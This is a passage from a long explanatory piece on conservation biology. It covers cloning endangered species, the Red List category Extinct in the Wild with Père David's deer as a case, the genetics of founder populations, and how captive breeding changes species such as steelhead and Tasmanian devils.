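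The relative has to be close enough for its egg to work with the foreign nucleus. One team put nuclei from the gaur, a wild ox, into 692 eggs from domestic cattle. It got 81 early embryos, eight pregnancies and one live calf, which died two days later. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025) lists 56 species and subspecies that researchers have cloned to live birth or hatching. In five of them no clone became a healthy adult, and all five had been cloned with eggs from another species or subspecies. It can also matter which of two species supplies the egg. Common frogs cloned with Japanese brown frogs' eggs were infertile, while the reverse combination produced fertile adults.

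Novak and colleagues are more optimistic about cloning than most earlier reviewers. The scientists they surveyed said that conservation cloning projects had ended mainly for lack of money, not because of a biological barrier. Several of the team work for Revive & Restore or the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, so they have an interest in that answer, but the cloned ferrets and the success of commercial livestock cloning partly support it. But all 15 kinds of animal they list as successfully cloned for conservation are mammals, and the failed attempts include three fish and an amphibian. A species with no close living relative might also have no animal to supply the egg or the womb.

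A newborn also needs company. A photograph in BBC Science Focus' *Endangered ferret cloned from specimen frozen for 30 years* shows Elizabeth Ann with her surrogate mother and domestic ferret siblings. She could later join a breeding programme whose staff know how to raise her species. The programme's Colorado centre has 40 acres for preparing kits for the wild.

A northern white rhino calf would have only Najin and Fatu to show it how northern white rhinos behave. According to the Max Delbrück Center's *The first successful transfer of a rhino embryo*, BioRescue's leader, Thomas Hildebrandt, wants the calf to live with them so that it can learn social behaviour, and in early 2024 he thought it could be born in two to three years. An outside expert told National Geographic that rhinos learn behaviours and "don't have them genetically hard-wired".

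Little time remains to produce a northern white rhino calf while both surviving females, Najin and Fatu, are alive. A white rhino pregnancy lasts about 16 months, so an embryo transfer made after April 2026 could not produce a calf before about August 2027. Najin would then be 38, and her keepers expect the two to live to about 40. Fatu is 11 years younger, so the calf may still have her as a companion after Najin dies. But both females grew up in a zoo, and there may be much about life in the wild that they cannot teach a calf. Southern white rhinos could teach it some of this if the two subspecies behave alike.

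Finally, the animal needs somewhere to live. *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse* (Koshmrl, October 2026) reported that no ferrets were left at the place where the founders came from. Drought and plague, a bacterial disease that kills both ferrets and prairie dogs, had devastated the prairie dog colony there. The species is not thriving anywhere, though it is doing comparatively well in another part of Wyoming, the Shirley Basin (Koshmrl, 2026, *Black-footed ferrets aren't thriving anywhere*). Revive & Restore hopes to give ferrets inherited resistance to plague so that they no longer need vaccines, but resistant ferrets would still starve if plague killed the prairie dogs they eat.

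Poaching is the main danger to the rhino. A poacher killed the last wild northern white rhino in Uganda for its horn in 1983, according to Mongabay's *World Rhino Day* (2026). Conservationists have since brought other rhinos back to the country, so the northern white could conceivably return. But a calf from a frozen embryo would grow the same valuable horn, and Ol Pejeta protects its rhinos with dogs, an electric fence and motion-sensor cameras.

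### Freezers and the will to protect habitat

Frozen cells could make it harder to protect the places where animals live. Saving a prairie or a forest means restricting farming, mining or building, which is often very expensive. If politicians and voters believe scientists can bring a species back later, they may be less willing to pay for that protection now.

This worry has some basis. Colossal Biosciences has engineered wolves to resemble the extinct dire wolf. After it announced the first of them in April 2025, US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department includes the Fish and Wildlife Service, wrote on X that "de-extinction" could become a bedrock of species conservation and that the country should celebrate removals from the endangered list instead of additions. But the wolves hardly show that revival can replace habitat. Colossal now has five, on a guarded reserve at a secret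 location, and it is unclear what would happen if they roamed free, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026).

People who run revival programmes reply that they want both assisted reproduction and habitat protection. The Fish and Wildlife Service calls cloning "not a replacement" for reintroduction and habitat conservation, and BioRescue acknowledges that research alone cannot save the northern white rhino. BioRescue members also surveyed people in Czechia, Germany and Italy and found broad support for assisted reproduction in conservation when it accompanies habitat protection and zoo breeding. The survey suggests that many people do not see these approaches as alternatives, but it cannot show how governments will divide their budgets.

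vonHoldt and colleagues, some of whom work for Colossal, add that biotechnology companies can bring in new money. Conservation certainly needs it: most imperilled species in the United States receive less than $1,000 a year towards their recovery. Whether the companies' money comes on top of public funding or gives governments an excuse to cut it is a separate question, and the example of the Human Genome Project, which vonHoldt and colleagues cite as a precedent, does not settle it.

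This worry is a good reason to reject any plan that gives up habitat for a promise to revive species later, but a much weaker reason not to freeze cells. Storing cells doesn't reduce habitat, and they usually have to be collected while an animal is alive or soon after it dies. vonHoldt and colleagues want biologists to bank cells from wild animals whenever they can, but to use biotechnology only as a last resort for species that conventional methods have failed to restore.

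## Père David's deer and the category Extinct in the Wild

After the last herds of Père David's deer in China died, the species recovered from 18 live animals on an English estate, without the use of frozen cells or tissue. China alone now has more than 14,000, but the Red List still classes the species as Extinct in the Wild.

The deer, called milu in Chinese, swims well and lived in the marshes and floodplains of eastern China. By the nineteenth century its last known herd lived in the emperor's hunting park south of Beijing. According to Rio Safari's *Pere david's deer*, the park covered 200 km² and had been closed to outsiders since the Yuan dynasty, which fell in 1368. The French missionary Armand David came across the herd in 1865, and a zoologist in Paris described the species the next year.

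Sources disagree about when the deer disappeared everywhere else. The American Society of Mammalogists' *Elaphurus davidianus* dates the deer's extinction in the wild to the third or fourth century, but Smith and colleagues list a last wild record from 1868. If the later date is right, a few deer were still living in the wild when David found the captive ones.

The park's wall protected the deer from hunters but confined almost the whole species to one place. In 1895 a flood breached the wall, and hungry people killed many of the deer that escaped. Soldiers killed most of the rest in 1900, during the Boxer Uprising. European zoos had acquired a few deer by then, and the Duke of Bedford gathered them at Woburn Abbey, his estate in England. Only 11 of the 18 deer he collected have living descendants.

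For decades nearly every living Père David's deer was at Woburn, where one disease outbreak could have ended the species. Woburn's owners began sending deer to other collections in the 1940s. In 2022 Smith and colleagues counted 6,796 captive animals at 138 institutions.

The deer returned to China in 1985, when a group from Woburn went to the site of the old hunting park. Whipsnade and other zoos sent a second group in 1986, which started the herd at Dafeng, a coastal reserve north of Shanghai. Both groups were kept in enclosures at first, which is probably why Smith and colleagues date the first reintroduction to 1993. China had more than 14,000 of the deer by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Milu deer population keeps steady rise in China's Inner Mongolia* (2026). More than 8,800 of them live at Dafeng, according to Xinhua's *Population of milu deer exceeds 8,800 in Dafeng Milu National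 Nature Reserve* (2026).

### Which herds count as wild

The Mammal Diversity Database's *Elaphurus davidianus* gives the deer's current Red List status as Extinct in the Wild. In 1996 IUCN rated it Critically Endangered because fewer than 50 mature animals lived in the wild, according to RedOrbit's *Père David’s Deer, Elaphurus davidianus*. In 2008 IUCN concluded that there were no wild deer, because all the herds were still under captive management. The herds in China had grown between the two assessments, so the worse rating probably reflects a stricter view of what counts as wild.

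Under IUCN's guidelines, a managed population does not count as wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive help. Before a species can leave the Extinct in the Wild category, a reintroduced population must also have survived at least five years and produced viable offspring.

Some of China's herds might fail the first test. In 2021 the authorities released 27 deer in Inner Mongolia, well north of the other herds, and there are now 74. But managers give them extra food in winter, and it is unclear how many would survive without it.

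The deer at Dafeng have a better claim to being a wild population. More than 4,000 of them now live in the wild (Wang, 2026, *La population de cerfs Milu dépasse les 8 800 individus*). A herd of that size is unlikely to disappear within ten years even if its managers stop helping, so the Extinct in the Wild listing looks out of date. That would not be unusual, since about a third of the assessments for Critically Endangered species are more than a decade old, according to Smith and colleagues.

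A species' Red List category depends heavily on whether assessors accept a herd as wild. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, disappeared from the wild in 1972 and returned from captivity in 1982. In December 2026 IUCN moved it to Near Threatened, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). A species with fewer than 1,000 mature animals qualifies as Vulnerable, and the oryx now has more than 1,200, as Nitnaware (2026) reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. China has more than ten times as many Père David's deer, but none of them count towards the species' Red List category until an assessor accepts at least one herd as wild.

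### Why captive populations have no risk rating

Assessors choose between the three threatened categories, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered, by looking at how fast the wild population is shrinking, how many mature individuals remain and how large an area they occupy. These measures do not apply to a species with no wild population. Assessors list it as Extinct in the Wild without estimating how likely its captive members are to die out, and IUCN does not count that category as threatened.

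Captive animals should be left out of these figures because they can mask the loss of wild populations. The scimitar-horned oryx, a North African relative of the Arabian oryx, has about 23,000 members in captivity. Counting them would make the species look safe even though it had vanished from the desert.

The Red List does not show when a captive population is failing. The Catarina pupfish, a small fish from springs in north-eastern Mexico, disappeared from the wild in 1994 and died out in captivity 20 years later. Donal Smith, who led the survey, told Mongabay that its keepers had coordinated poorly and that by the time anyone recognised the crisis, it was too late. IUCN did not declare the fish extinct until 2019.

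A separate rating for captive populations would give that warning without making wild ones look healthier than they are. Biologists already have a suitable method, population viability analysis, which simulates a population's births, deaths and accidents many times and counts how often it dies out. Smith and colleagues found such analyses for at least eight animal species that are Extinct in the Wild, but knew of only three whose managers currently used the results.

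### The 2023 survey

Smith and colleagues made the first broad attempt to find out how these species are doing. They started with the 82 that the Red List classed as Extinct in the Wild in 2022, 38 animals and 44 plants, and concluded that ten did not belong in that category. Two had since died out, three probably still had wild members, and three were duplicate names for plants that still grow wild. The status of the other two was unknown. One was a Hawaiian cricket that nobody had recorded anywhere since it was first described in 1910.

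That left 72 genuine cases, 33 animals and 39 plants. For the animals, the researchers used a database that more than 1,100 zoos and aquariums keep up to date, and for the plants, a similar database of botanical collections. They filled gaps by checking published reports and asking specialists. The counts may miss animals in private hands, especially among eight Mexican freshwater fish that hobbyists keep.

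The captive populations differ enormously in size, as this selection from the data of Smith and colleagues shows:

| Species | Animals collected (founders still represented) | Captive population in 2022 | Institutions | First release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scimitar-horned oryx | 48–60 | about 23,000 | more than 133 | 2016 |
| Père David's deer | 18 (11) | 6,796 | 138 | 1993 |
| Spix's macaw | 17 (7) | 202 | 5 | 2022 |
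| Socorro dove | 17 | 159 | 38 | none |
| Guam kingfisher | 29 (16) | 135 | 24 | none |
| Alagoas curassow | 5 (3) | 90 | 2 | 2019 |
| Ameca shiner | 6 | 30 | 1 | 2016 |

Geneticists recommend starting a captive population with at least 30 to 50 individuals. Of the 13 animal species with usable records, eight started with fewer than 30. At least seven of the plants descend from a single individual. One of these, the cycad *Encephalartos relictus*, is known only from a male plant that its discoverer moved to his farm in 1971. Without a female it cannot produce seed, so growers can multiply it only by dividing the plant.

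The researchers found population figures for 30 animal species. Half had fewer than 500 members, and only six had more than 1,900. At least 23 lived in fewer than ten institutions, which left them vulnerable to a disease outbreak or a budget cut. Spreading animals across more institutions reduces that risk but creates smaller groups, which become inbred faster unless keepers exchange animals. No species had a formal global breeding programme, although at least eight lived in more than one region.

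Seed banks could protect most of the plants cheaply, but they held only 11 of the 39. Smith and colleagues estimated that 31 of 35 species produce seeds that tolerate drying. They based four of these classifications on existing records and predicted the other 27 with a statistical model that uses relatives, climate and seed weight. Even if the model is wrong about several species, many more could be banked than are. Botanic gardens may have some seeds of their own, but most of the plants depend on gardeners continuing to grow them.

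### Species that returned and species that died out

According to Mongabay, 95 species have survived only in human care at some point since 1950. Twelve have wild populations again, 11 have died out, and the other 72 still survive only in human care.

The species returned to the wild include the European bison, which descends from 12 founders. Its wild population grew from about 1,800 in 2003 to more than 6,200 in 2019, according to Discover Wildlife's *European bison sees conservation success, yet 31 other species declared Extinct*. Few of the others have done so well, and half of the 12 returned species were still Critically Endangered in 2022.

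Smith told Mongabay that failures are about as common as successes. The totals support this, but some of the failures are poor evidence about captive breeding because the rescue came too late for any breeding. Conservationists caught only three Christmas Island whiptail skinks, all female. The Pinta tortoise was down to one animal, and the last known po'ouli, a Hawaiian bird, died 78 days after its capture. Five of the other losses were *Partula* snails from the Society Islands in the Pacific, where an introduced predatory snail had eaten the wild populations.

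For most of the 72 remaining species, the outcome is not yet known. Conservationists had tried to return 22 of the 33 animal species to the wild, but only nine of the 39 plants. Nobody knows where seven species of *Brugmansia* grew in the wild. These are South American shrubs with large trumpet-shaped flowers. Guam was still unsafe for its native kingfisher.

The Red List's own count has risen since the survey. Surf Wiki's *List of animals that are extinct in the wild* gives 41 animal species for 2026, up from 38 in 2022. The rise may not mean that more species are disappearing from the wild, because IUCN keeps adding species to its assessments. The Red List covered 175,909 species by July 2026, according to Artensterben's *2026* (2026). The 41 include the snail *Partula faba*, even though its last member died in 2015.

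The official count misses other species because assessors are slow to declare a wild population gone. Smith and colleagues found a median gap of 11 years between the last wild sighting of a species and its first listing as Extinct in the Wild. A captive population can die out sooner than that. Parreyss' thermal snail lost its only habitat, a warm lake in Romania, in 2014, and the last captive snail died in 2016. In July 2026, the IUCN listed the species as extinct.

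### How many animals are enough

The advice to start with 30 to 50 founders follows from simple probability. If a variant makes up a share p of a gene's copies in the wild population, the chance that N randomly chosen founders, with two copies each, all lack it is

(1 − p)^(2N)

A group of 11 founders would lack a variant with a 5% share about 32% of the time (0.95²²), and a group of 30 would lack it about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Adding founders beyond 50 helps little except to capture very rare variants. The calculation underestimates the loss for Père David's deer because its founders came from a herd that had probably lost many variants during its long confinement.

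After that, the outcome depends on how large the population grows and how long it stays in captivity. A common recommendation is an effective population size (Ne) of at least 500, because at that size mutation adds new variation roughly as fast as genetic drift removes it. In captive populations, Ne averages 0.26 of the head count, so an Ne of 500 takes about 1,900 animals. Some geneticists argue for an Ne of 1,000, which would take about 3,800.

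If Ne stays constant, the share of the original heterozygosity that remains after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

Over the Socorro dove's 37 generations in captivity, a population with an effective size (Ne) of 50 would keep 0.99³⁷, or about 69%, of its heterozygosity, and one with an Ne of 500 would keep 0.999³⁷, or about 96%. At the average ratio of Ne to actual population size, 0.26, the 159 doves would have an Ne of about 41, and a population of that effective size would keep about 64%.

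The dove's real figure may well be lower, because its numbers have varied and small generations lose a disproportionate amount of diversity. A population with an Ne of 500 for 36 generations and 5 for one keeps 0.999³⁶ × 0.9, or about 87%, of its heterozygosity. It loses more in the one small generation than in the other 36 combined.

A population can keep its genetic diversity and still die out, for instance if a disease kills most of its members. Biologists therefore also estimate a minimum viable population, the smallest population with a given chance of lasting for a given time. Smith and colleagues cite three reviews, each covering many species. The median estimate in one was 1,377 individuals for a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. In another it was 4,169 for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, and in the third it was 5,816 for the same standard in vertebrates alone. Estimates vary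 widely between species, so the median may be a poor guide to any one of them. They also depend on the standard chosen, and biological evidence can't determine whether a 10% risk of extinction within a century is acceptable.

These thresholds are most useful for deciding where to act first. In August 2026 two American organisations committed $200 million to recovery projects for 100 species that are Critically Endangered or Extinct in the Wild, according to Mongabay's *100 species on the brink get a $200m conservation lifeline* (2026). That averages $2 million per species, so someone will have to set priorities. Managers can also use the arithmetic to find inexpensive improvements. A herd of 1,000 with the average ratio of 0.26 has an Ne of 260. If its managers raised the ratio to 0.52 by letting more males breed, Ne would increase as much as if they doubled the herd.

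Smith and colleagues emphasise that a species that falls below a threshold can still recover. Père David's deer has only 11 founders and breeds well. Perhaps centuries in a closed herd had already removed many of its most harmful genetic variants, because animals that inherited two copies of one died or failed to breed. The Hawaiian tree *Hibiscadelphus giffardianus* came back from seeds of the only individual ever found. These two species were lucky, and others that started with so few members have died out.

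A large population does not guarantee a return to the wild either. The inconnu, a fish related to salmon, survives because hatcheries breed it, and they release young fish into its native waters. But dams on the Volga, Ural and Terek rivers have cut off its spawning grounds, and biologists do not think any of the released fish have bred. Other species have habitat to return to, but generations in captivity may have left the animals less able to live there.

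Dalrymple, Abeli and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Threats and Ecosystem Intactness to Enable Action for Extinct in the Wild Species*, sort species by whether anyone can remove the threats that wiped them out in the wild. They put Père David's deer among the species whose threats managers have reduced or eliminated. Although the scimitar-horned oryx has several times as many captive members, they put it among the species that need major habitat restoration or control of threats before they can recover in the wild.

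## How captive breeding changes a species: fruit flies, trout and zoo animals

A species' captive descendants may be poorly suited to its old habitat, even after managers remove the threats there. *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs* (Williams and Hoffman, 2009) cites a review in which 13% of reintroductions of captive-born animals led to a self-sustaining population, compared with 31% of projects that moved wild-born animals. Part of the gap may be due to upbringing, because captive animals can miss skills that wild ones learn from their elders. But captivity also changes what animals inherit. Captive populations can undergo what biologists call genetic adaptation to captivity, which is inherited change that suits them to captive conditions and often harms them in the wild.

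### How captivity changes selection

A young trout that ignores predators soon gets eaten in a river but survives in a hatchery tank, where it may outgrow its cautious siblings if its boldness gets it more food. Regular meals likewise protect poor foragers, and an animal whose keeper chooses its mate does not have to compete for one. Genetic variants that were harmful in the wild become harmless, and a few become useful and spread.

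According to *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs* (Frankham, 2008), most of the variants that spread in captivity were rare in the wild because they were harmful there. They are also partly recessive, meaning that a single copy has a relatively weak effect. Natural selection therefore never completely removes them, and some founders bring them into captivity.

Animals that tolerate handling and breed readily in cages tend to leave the most young, so captive populations can become tamer even though keepers rarely intend it. Other traits decline because captivity no longer selects for them. Williams and Hoffman report that Mallorcan midwife toads developed their defences against predators more slowly and less fully after 9 to 12 generations in captivity.

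Inbreeding is a separate problem in the same populations. It lowers fitness, the number of surviving offspring an animal leaves, both in zoos and in the wild. New harmful mutations also accumulate over the generations because food and veterinary care keep their carriers alive. A population adapting to captivity, by contrast, breeds better there as it becomes less able to live elsewhere, so its keepers could easily mistake the change for success.

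### Fifty generations of fruit flies

Fruit flies breed quickly enough for researchers to watch this happen in many populations at once. Woodworth, Montgomery and colleagues (2002), in *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations*, kept 23 populations in comfortable laboratory conditions for 50 generations. Two had an effective population size (Ne) of 500, three had 250, four had 100, six had 50 and eight had 25. They then measured how well the flies reproduced in those conditions and in harsher ones meant to represent the wild.

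In the comfortable conditions, the small populations had lost fitness through inbreeding, while some of the large ones had gained a little. In the "wild" conditions, all 23 populations had fitness 64–86% below that of control flies. Genetic tests pointed to inbreeding and adaptation to captivity as the causes. Mid-sized populations lost somewhat less fitness than the largest and smallest, probably because inbreeding caused most of the loss in the small populations and adaptation caused most of it in the large ones. Some of the largest populations would have seemed the healthiest if judged only by how they bred in captivity.

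Few zoo populations have been through 50 generations, but much of the change comes early. Gilligan and Frankham (2003), in *Dynamics of genetic adaptation to captivity*, followed large fruit fly populations for up to 87 generations. By then, the flies' fitness in captivity had risen to 3.33 times its starting level. They made a quarter of their eventual gain within 6 generations and half within 15. After that the gains shrank steadily, and the fitted curve was almost flat by the end.

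### Hatchery steelhead

Steelhead are rainbow trout that migrate to the sea and return to rivers to breed. Hatcheries typically keep the young for about a year and then release them, so the fish spend most of their lives in the wild. Researchers can catch returning adults at a dam, take tissue samples, and later use DNA to work out which adults produced the next generation.

In 2007 the biologists Hitoshi Araki, Becky Cooper and Michael Blouin used this method on the first two generations of hatchery steelhead in Oregon's Hood River. They reconstructed a three-generation pedigree and concluded that the genetic effects of captivity reduced later breeding success in the wild by 40% for each generation reared in captivity (abstract quoted in Fritsch, 2007, *Presentation on Relative fitness of hatchery and wild steelhead*).

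The best evidence that the effect is genetic comes from fish raised under the same conditions. Hatchery staff bred some wild steelhead with each other and some with first-generation hatchery fish, then raised all the young together. After release, fish with one hatchery parent left 55–60% as many offspring as fish with two wild parents (Christie, Ford and Blouin, 2014, *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*).

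The damage also persisted in steelhead born in the wild. Those with two hatchery parents had 37% of the breeding success of those with two wild parents, while those with one hatchery parent had 87%, according to Scientific American's *Watering Down the Fishery Gene Pool*. The second hatchery parent reduced breeding success far more than the first, which fits Frankham's argument that the variants responsible are partly recessive.

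Inbreeding alone cannot explain the Hood River results, because first-generation hatchery fish produced almost twice as many returning offspring as wild fish when both were bred in the hatchery. The wild parents that did best in the hatchery also had the offspring that did worst in the river. Faster growth may be part of the reason. *Offspring of first-generation hatchery steelhead trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) grow faster* found that the offspring of first-generation hatchery fish outgrew those of wild fish in the hatchery but survived less well outside it.

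Steelhead do not seem to lose a constant 40% of their fitness with each captive-reared generation, so the 22% (0.6³) that this rate would leave after three generations is unreliable. According to CBFish, a database of fish projects in the Columbia River basin, first-generation Hood River hatchery fish have about 85% of the fitness of wild fish, and the second generation has about 55% of the fitness of the first. That leaves about 47% after two generations, whereas a constant 40% loss would leave 36%. Old hatchery stocks in the same river still have 10–30% of wild fitness. A constant 40% loss would take a stock below 10% in five generations, so any stock older than that must have declined more slowly. The fruit fly results suggest that the decline slows because adaptation slows as the useful variants become common.

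The 40% also comes from one species in one river. Two other projects, on coho salmon in Oregon's Umpqua River and Chinook salmon in Washington's Wenatchee River, compared hatchery fish with more and less hatchery ancestry and found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most salmon leave no surviving offspring and a few leave many, so chance strongly affects the averages. In simulations by Christie and colleagues, even samples of more than 400 fish had little power to detect a 10% difference in fitness.

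Across 51 estimates from six studies, hatchery fish with mostly local parents averaged half the breeding success of wild fish. This figure includes the effects of growing up in a tank, so the inherited part could be much smaller. One of the six programmes, on Chinook salmon in Idaho, bred almost exclusively from wild parents. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness*, by the programme's own researchers, reported a minimal reduction in fitness, but its main comparison left out adults with no returning offspring. When Christie and colleagues included those adults, they estimated that the hatchery fish had 63% of the breeding success of wild fish.

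A short programme can still do more good than harm. Berejikian and Van Doornik (2018), in *Increased natural reproduction and genetic diversity*, monitored steelhead for 17 years and found 2.6 times as many nests in the generation after a captive-rearing programme, while nest numbers in four rivers without one stayed level or declined. A hatchery can protect so many young fish that the population grows even if each one breeds less well, but continuing for many generations is dangerous.

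Steelhead from a second river also show inherited changes after a single generation in captivity. Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, caught hatchery-born and wild-born adults in Oregon's Siletz River, bred them in every combination, and raised the young in identical conditions. They measured gene activity in 120 of the young and found that it differed in 385 genes between the offspring of two hatchery parents and those of two wild parents. Many of these genes affect growth, immunity and metabolism. If the mothers' condition had caused the differences, a similar number of genes should have differed between young with only a hatchery mother and young with only a hatchery father, but only five did. The changes may still be due partly to inherited chemical marks that alter gene activity without changing the DNA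 sequence.

### Zoo records

Zoos cannot raise control populations of rare animals, so researchers rely mainly on studbooks. The breeding programme for the Tasmanian devil, a carnivorous marsupial, is one of the most closely studied. Australian zoos and wildlife officials set up an insurance population in 2006 because a contagious cancer was killing devils in the wild.

Farquharson, Hogg and Grueber (2016), in *Pedigree analysis reveals a generational decline in reproductive success*, examined nine years of records for 338 Tasmanian devils at 17 sites. Captive-born females were less likely than wild-born ones to have a litter, and those that did had fewer young. In the larger fruit fly populations, by contrast, breeding improved in captivity. Poor development in captivity may explain some of the devils' decline, since wild-born mothers had grown up on different food and in different surroundings.

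In *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding* (2021), the same researchers, Farquharson, Hogg and Grueber, later looked for a general pattern across 12 mammal and three reptile species. They used studbooks with usable records for 37,484 animals to test whether the chance of surviving to breeding age changed with the number of generations an animal's ancestors had spent in captivity. Inbreeding usually increases over the same generations, so their statistical model separated the two effects.

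Over generations in captivity, the survival of young rose in red wolves, African wild dogs and western swamp tortoises, but fell in Tasmanian devils and black-and-white ruffed lemurs. The 15 species showed no overall trend, and closely related species did not respond alike, so a manager could not predict one species' response from another's. When the researchers left out young with a wild-born parent, survival seemed to fall slightly in every species as the number of generations the mother's line had spent in captivity increased, but the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

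Inbreeding had a clearer effect, reducing survival in all 15 species. Yet *No evidence of inbreeding depression in a Tasmanian devil insurance population* found no harm from inbreeding, even though the devils varied considerably in how inbred they were. The conflict may be partly statistical, because a model fitted to many species at once pulls each species' estimate towards the average. This helps when data are sparse but can hide an exception.

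Survival is only one part of fitness, and better care can raise it without any genetic change. *Contemporary genetic adaptation in zoos and conservation breeding programs* therefore used a more direct measure in 31 vertebrate populations, the additive genetic variance of fitness. This is roughly the part of the variation in reproductive success that animals pass on to their offspring. If it is zero, a population cannot adapt through natural selection. The study found widespread adaptive genetic change, with estimates comparable to those for wild populations, even though breeding programmes try to keep their animals genetically unchanged. The species included the scimitar-horned oryx, according to African Lion Safari's *Evolution in Zoos and Conservation Breeding Programs*.

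These studies measured success in captivity, so they cannot show how the animals would do after release. There is some direct evidence for Tasmanian devils. Grueber, Reid-Wainscoat and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing generations in captivity is associated with increased vulnerability of Tasmanian devils*, followed 69 devils released at two sites with roads nearby and established what happened to 50 of them. Vehicles killed 19, all within six weeks, and devils with more generations of captive ancestry were more likely to be killed. Age, sex and release site did not reliably predict the deaths. The link with captive ancestry held whether the researchers assumed that all the missing devils had died on roads or that all had survived.

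The cause may not be genetic. Devils that see keepers arrive by vehicle every day may learn to associate vehicles with food, and devils with more generations of captive ancestors also tended to come from different kinds of enclosure than those with fewer. The cause matters less for choosing which animals to release, and the programme decided to use pedigrees to rank devils for future releases.

### Why larger populations adapt more

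Frankham has put the main influences on adaptation to captivity into one equation, which Williams and Hoffman reproduce. It extends the breeder's equation that Franks and colleagues used for field mustard:

GA ≈ S × h² × Σ (1 − 1/(2Ne))^(i − 1), summed from i = 1 to t

GA is the total genetic change in fitness in captivity after t generations. S × h², selection strength times heritability as before, is the change in the first generation. The term in brackets reduces each later generation's change, because genetic drift keeps removing the variation that selection acts on. A large population loses variation more slowly, so it keeps adapting for longer.

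Over 50 generations, the sum is about 49 for a population with an Ne of 500 and about 32 for one with an Ne of 25, so the larger population adapts about 1.5 times as much. Over five generations the sums are 5.0 and 4.8, so population size hardly matters at first. The equation probably understates the difference, because chance can also outweigh weak selection in a small population. Selection is also constant in the equation, whereas the fruit flies' adaptation slowed long before drift could have used up the variation in a large population.

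Managers are usually advised to keep a captive population's effective size (Ne) above 500. This protects it from genetic drift and inbreeding, but also preserves more of the genetic variation that lets it adapt to captivity. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* describes this protection as in direct conflict with the goal of limiting adaptation to captivity.

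### Slowing the change

The most effective remedy is to keep a species in captivity for fewer generations. If the habitat is safe, managers can release animals early. Otherwise they can lengthen each generation by separating the sexes or using contraceptives to delay breeding. Animals that breed at six years old instead of three go through half as many generations in the same time. But the female Tasmanian devils that started breeding later had less success, and female white rhinos and African elephants that go many years without calving are prone to reproductive tract disorders. Williams and Hoffman consider delay impractical for small cats, whose fertility drops quickly with age.

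To preserve genetic diversity, most zoo programmes favour breeding from animals with few close relatives. This should also slow adaptation to captivity, because it keeps families that breed unusually well there from dominating the population. Managers compare animals by mean kinship, an animal's average relatedness to the rest of the population.

In *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, Lacy, Alaks and Walsh (2013) compared three breeding methods in white-footed mice. They started six populations from the same 20 wild-caught mice and bred them for up to 20 generations. In two populations they paired mice largely at random, in two they minimised mean kinship, and in two they selected against gnawing at the cage bars and repeated backflips, which they had assumed were signs of poor adaptation to captivity.

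They were wrong about the backflips, since mice that flipped more also reproduced better. Selecting against flipping sharply reduced breeding, and one of the two populations selected this way had died out by the tenth generation. In the other four populations, flipping greatly increased, more pairs bred, and they conceived sooner. Litter size and pup survival slowly fell, by about as much as expected from inbreeding. Near the end, the researchers crossed the two random populations with each other and did the same with the two managed by mean kinship. Litter size and pup survival recovered, but the flipping and faster breeding remained, which shows that crossing reversed the effects of inbreeding without undoing the adaptation.

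Choosing breeders by mean kinship therefore did not stop the mice from adapting, but it may have slowed them. *Inbreeding and selection shape genomic diversity in captive populations*, a genomic study of the mice, concludes that the method helps to temper adaptation. Houbara bustards, large birds of dry country, were also managed by mean kinship, and within five generations their body mass, courtship displays and production of sperm and eggs had evolved, according to Sauve, Hudecki and colleagues in *Improving species conservation plans under IUCN’s One Plan Approach*. A related method, giving every pair the same number of surviving offspring, halves the rate of adaptation in experiments, but Frankham found, surprisingly, that it does not reduce the harm to populations after release.

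Another remedy is to split one large population into several small ones. Each adapts less to captivity than a single large population would, and each loses different variants by chance, so together they can preserve more diversity. Managers then cross them before release to reverse the inbreeding. In fruit flies, small populations pooled this way had higher fitness than single populations of the same total size. In the mice, however, crossing came too late to reverse adaptation that had already happened. The small populations also have to survive until they are crossed, and managers may need to move an animal between them every generation or two to limit inbreeding.

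Bringing in animals from a surviving wild population slows adaptation to captivity, but it takes breeders from a population that may be close to extinction. Sperm frozen from the founders can have much the same effect. Studbook analysts count an animal's generations in captivity as the average of its parents' plus one, with wild-caught animals at zero. If a tenth-generation female mates with a male of her own generation, her young are eleventh-generation. If she is inseminated with a founder's sperm instead, they are sixth-generation, and if one of those daughters is then inseminated with another founder's sperm, her young are fourth-generation. This works only if someone froze the sperm in time and a laboratory has worked out how to freeze and thaw it for that species. Methods that succeed in one species often fail in another, and eggs are harder to freeze than sperm.

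## Songs and skills lost in captive-bred honeyeaters and crows

Frozen sperm can return lost genes to a captive population, but it cannot restore the culture that animals learn from one another, such as feeding techniques, migration routes and responses to predators. Birdsong is one of the easiest forms of animal culture to study, because researchers can compare recordings made decades apart. More than 40% of bird species belong to groups that learn their songs or calls, according to *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025).

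The regent honeyeater, a black-and-yellow songbird of south-eastern Australia, is losing its song in the wild and in zoos. It used to roam the region's woodlands in flocks of hundreds. People have cleared much of that woodland, and probably fewer than 250 birds remain in the wild, spread over about 300,000 km².

### How young males learn to sing

Only males sing the full song, which they use to attract females and defend a territory. A young male cannot learn it from his father, because adult males stop singing after their partners lay eggs and drive their young away before singing again. He has to find another adult male to copy during his first year, because his song is largely fixed by the end of it.

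In a large flock, a young male honeyeater could learn his song from many adult males. Today the breeding groups are often more than 100 km apart, and many young males probably never meet an adult male at the age when they learn to sing. They copy the songs of other species nearby instead. A male that has learned the wrong song cannot teach the right one, so the next generation of young males is even more likely to grow up without a teacher.

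### Atypical songs in the wild

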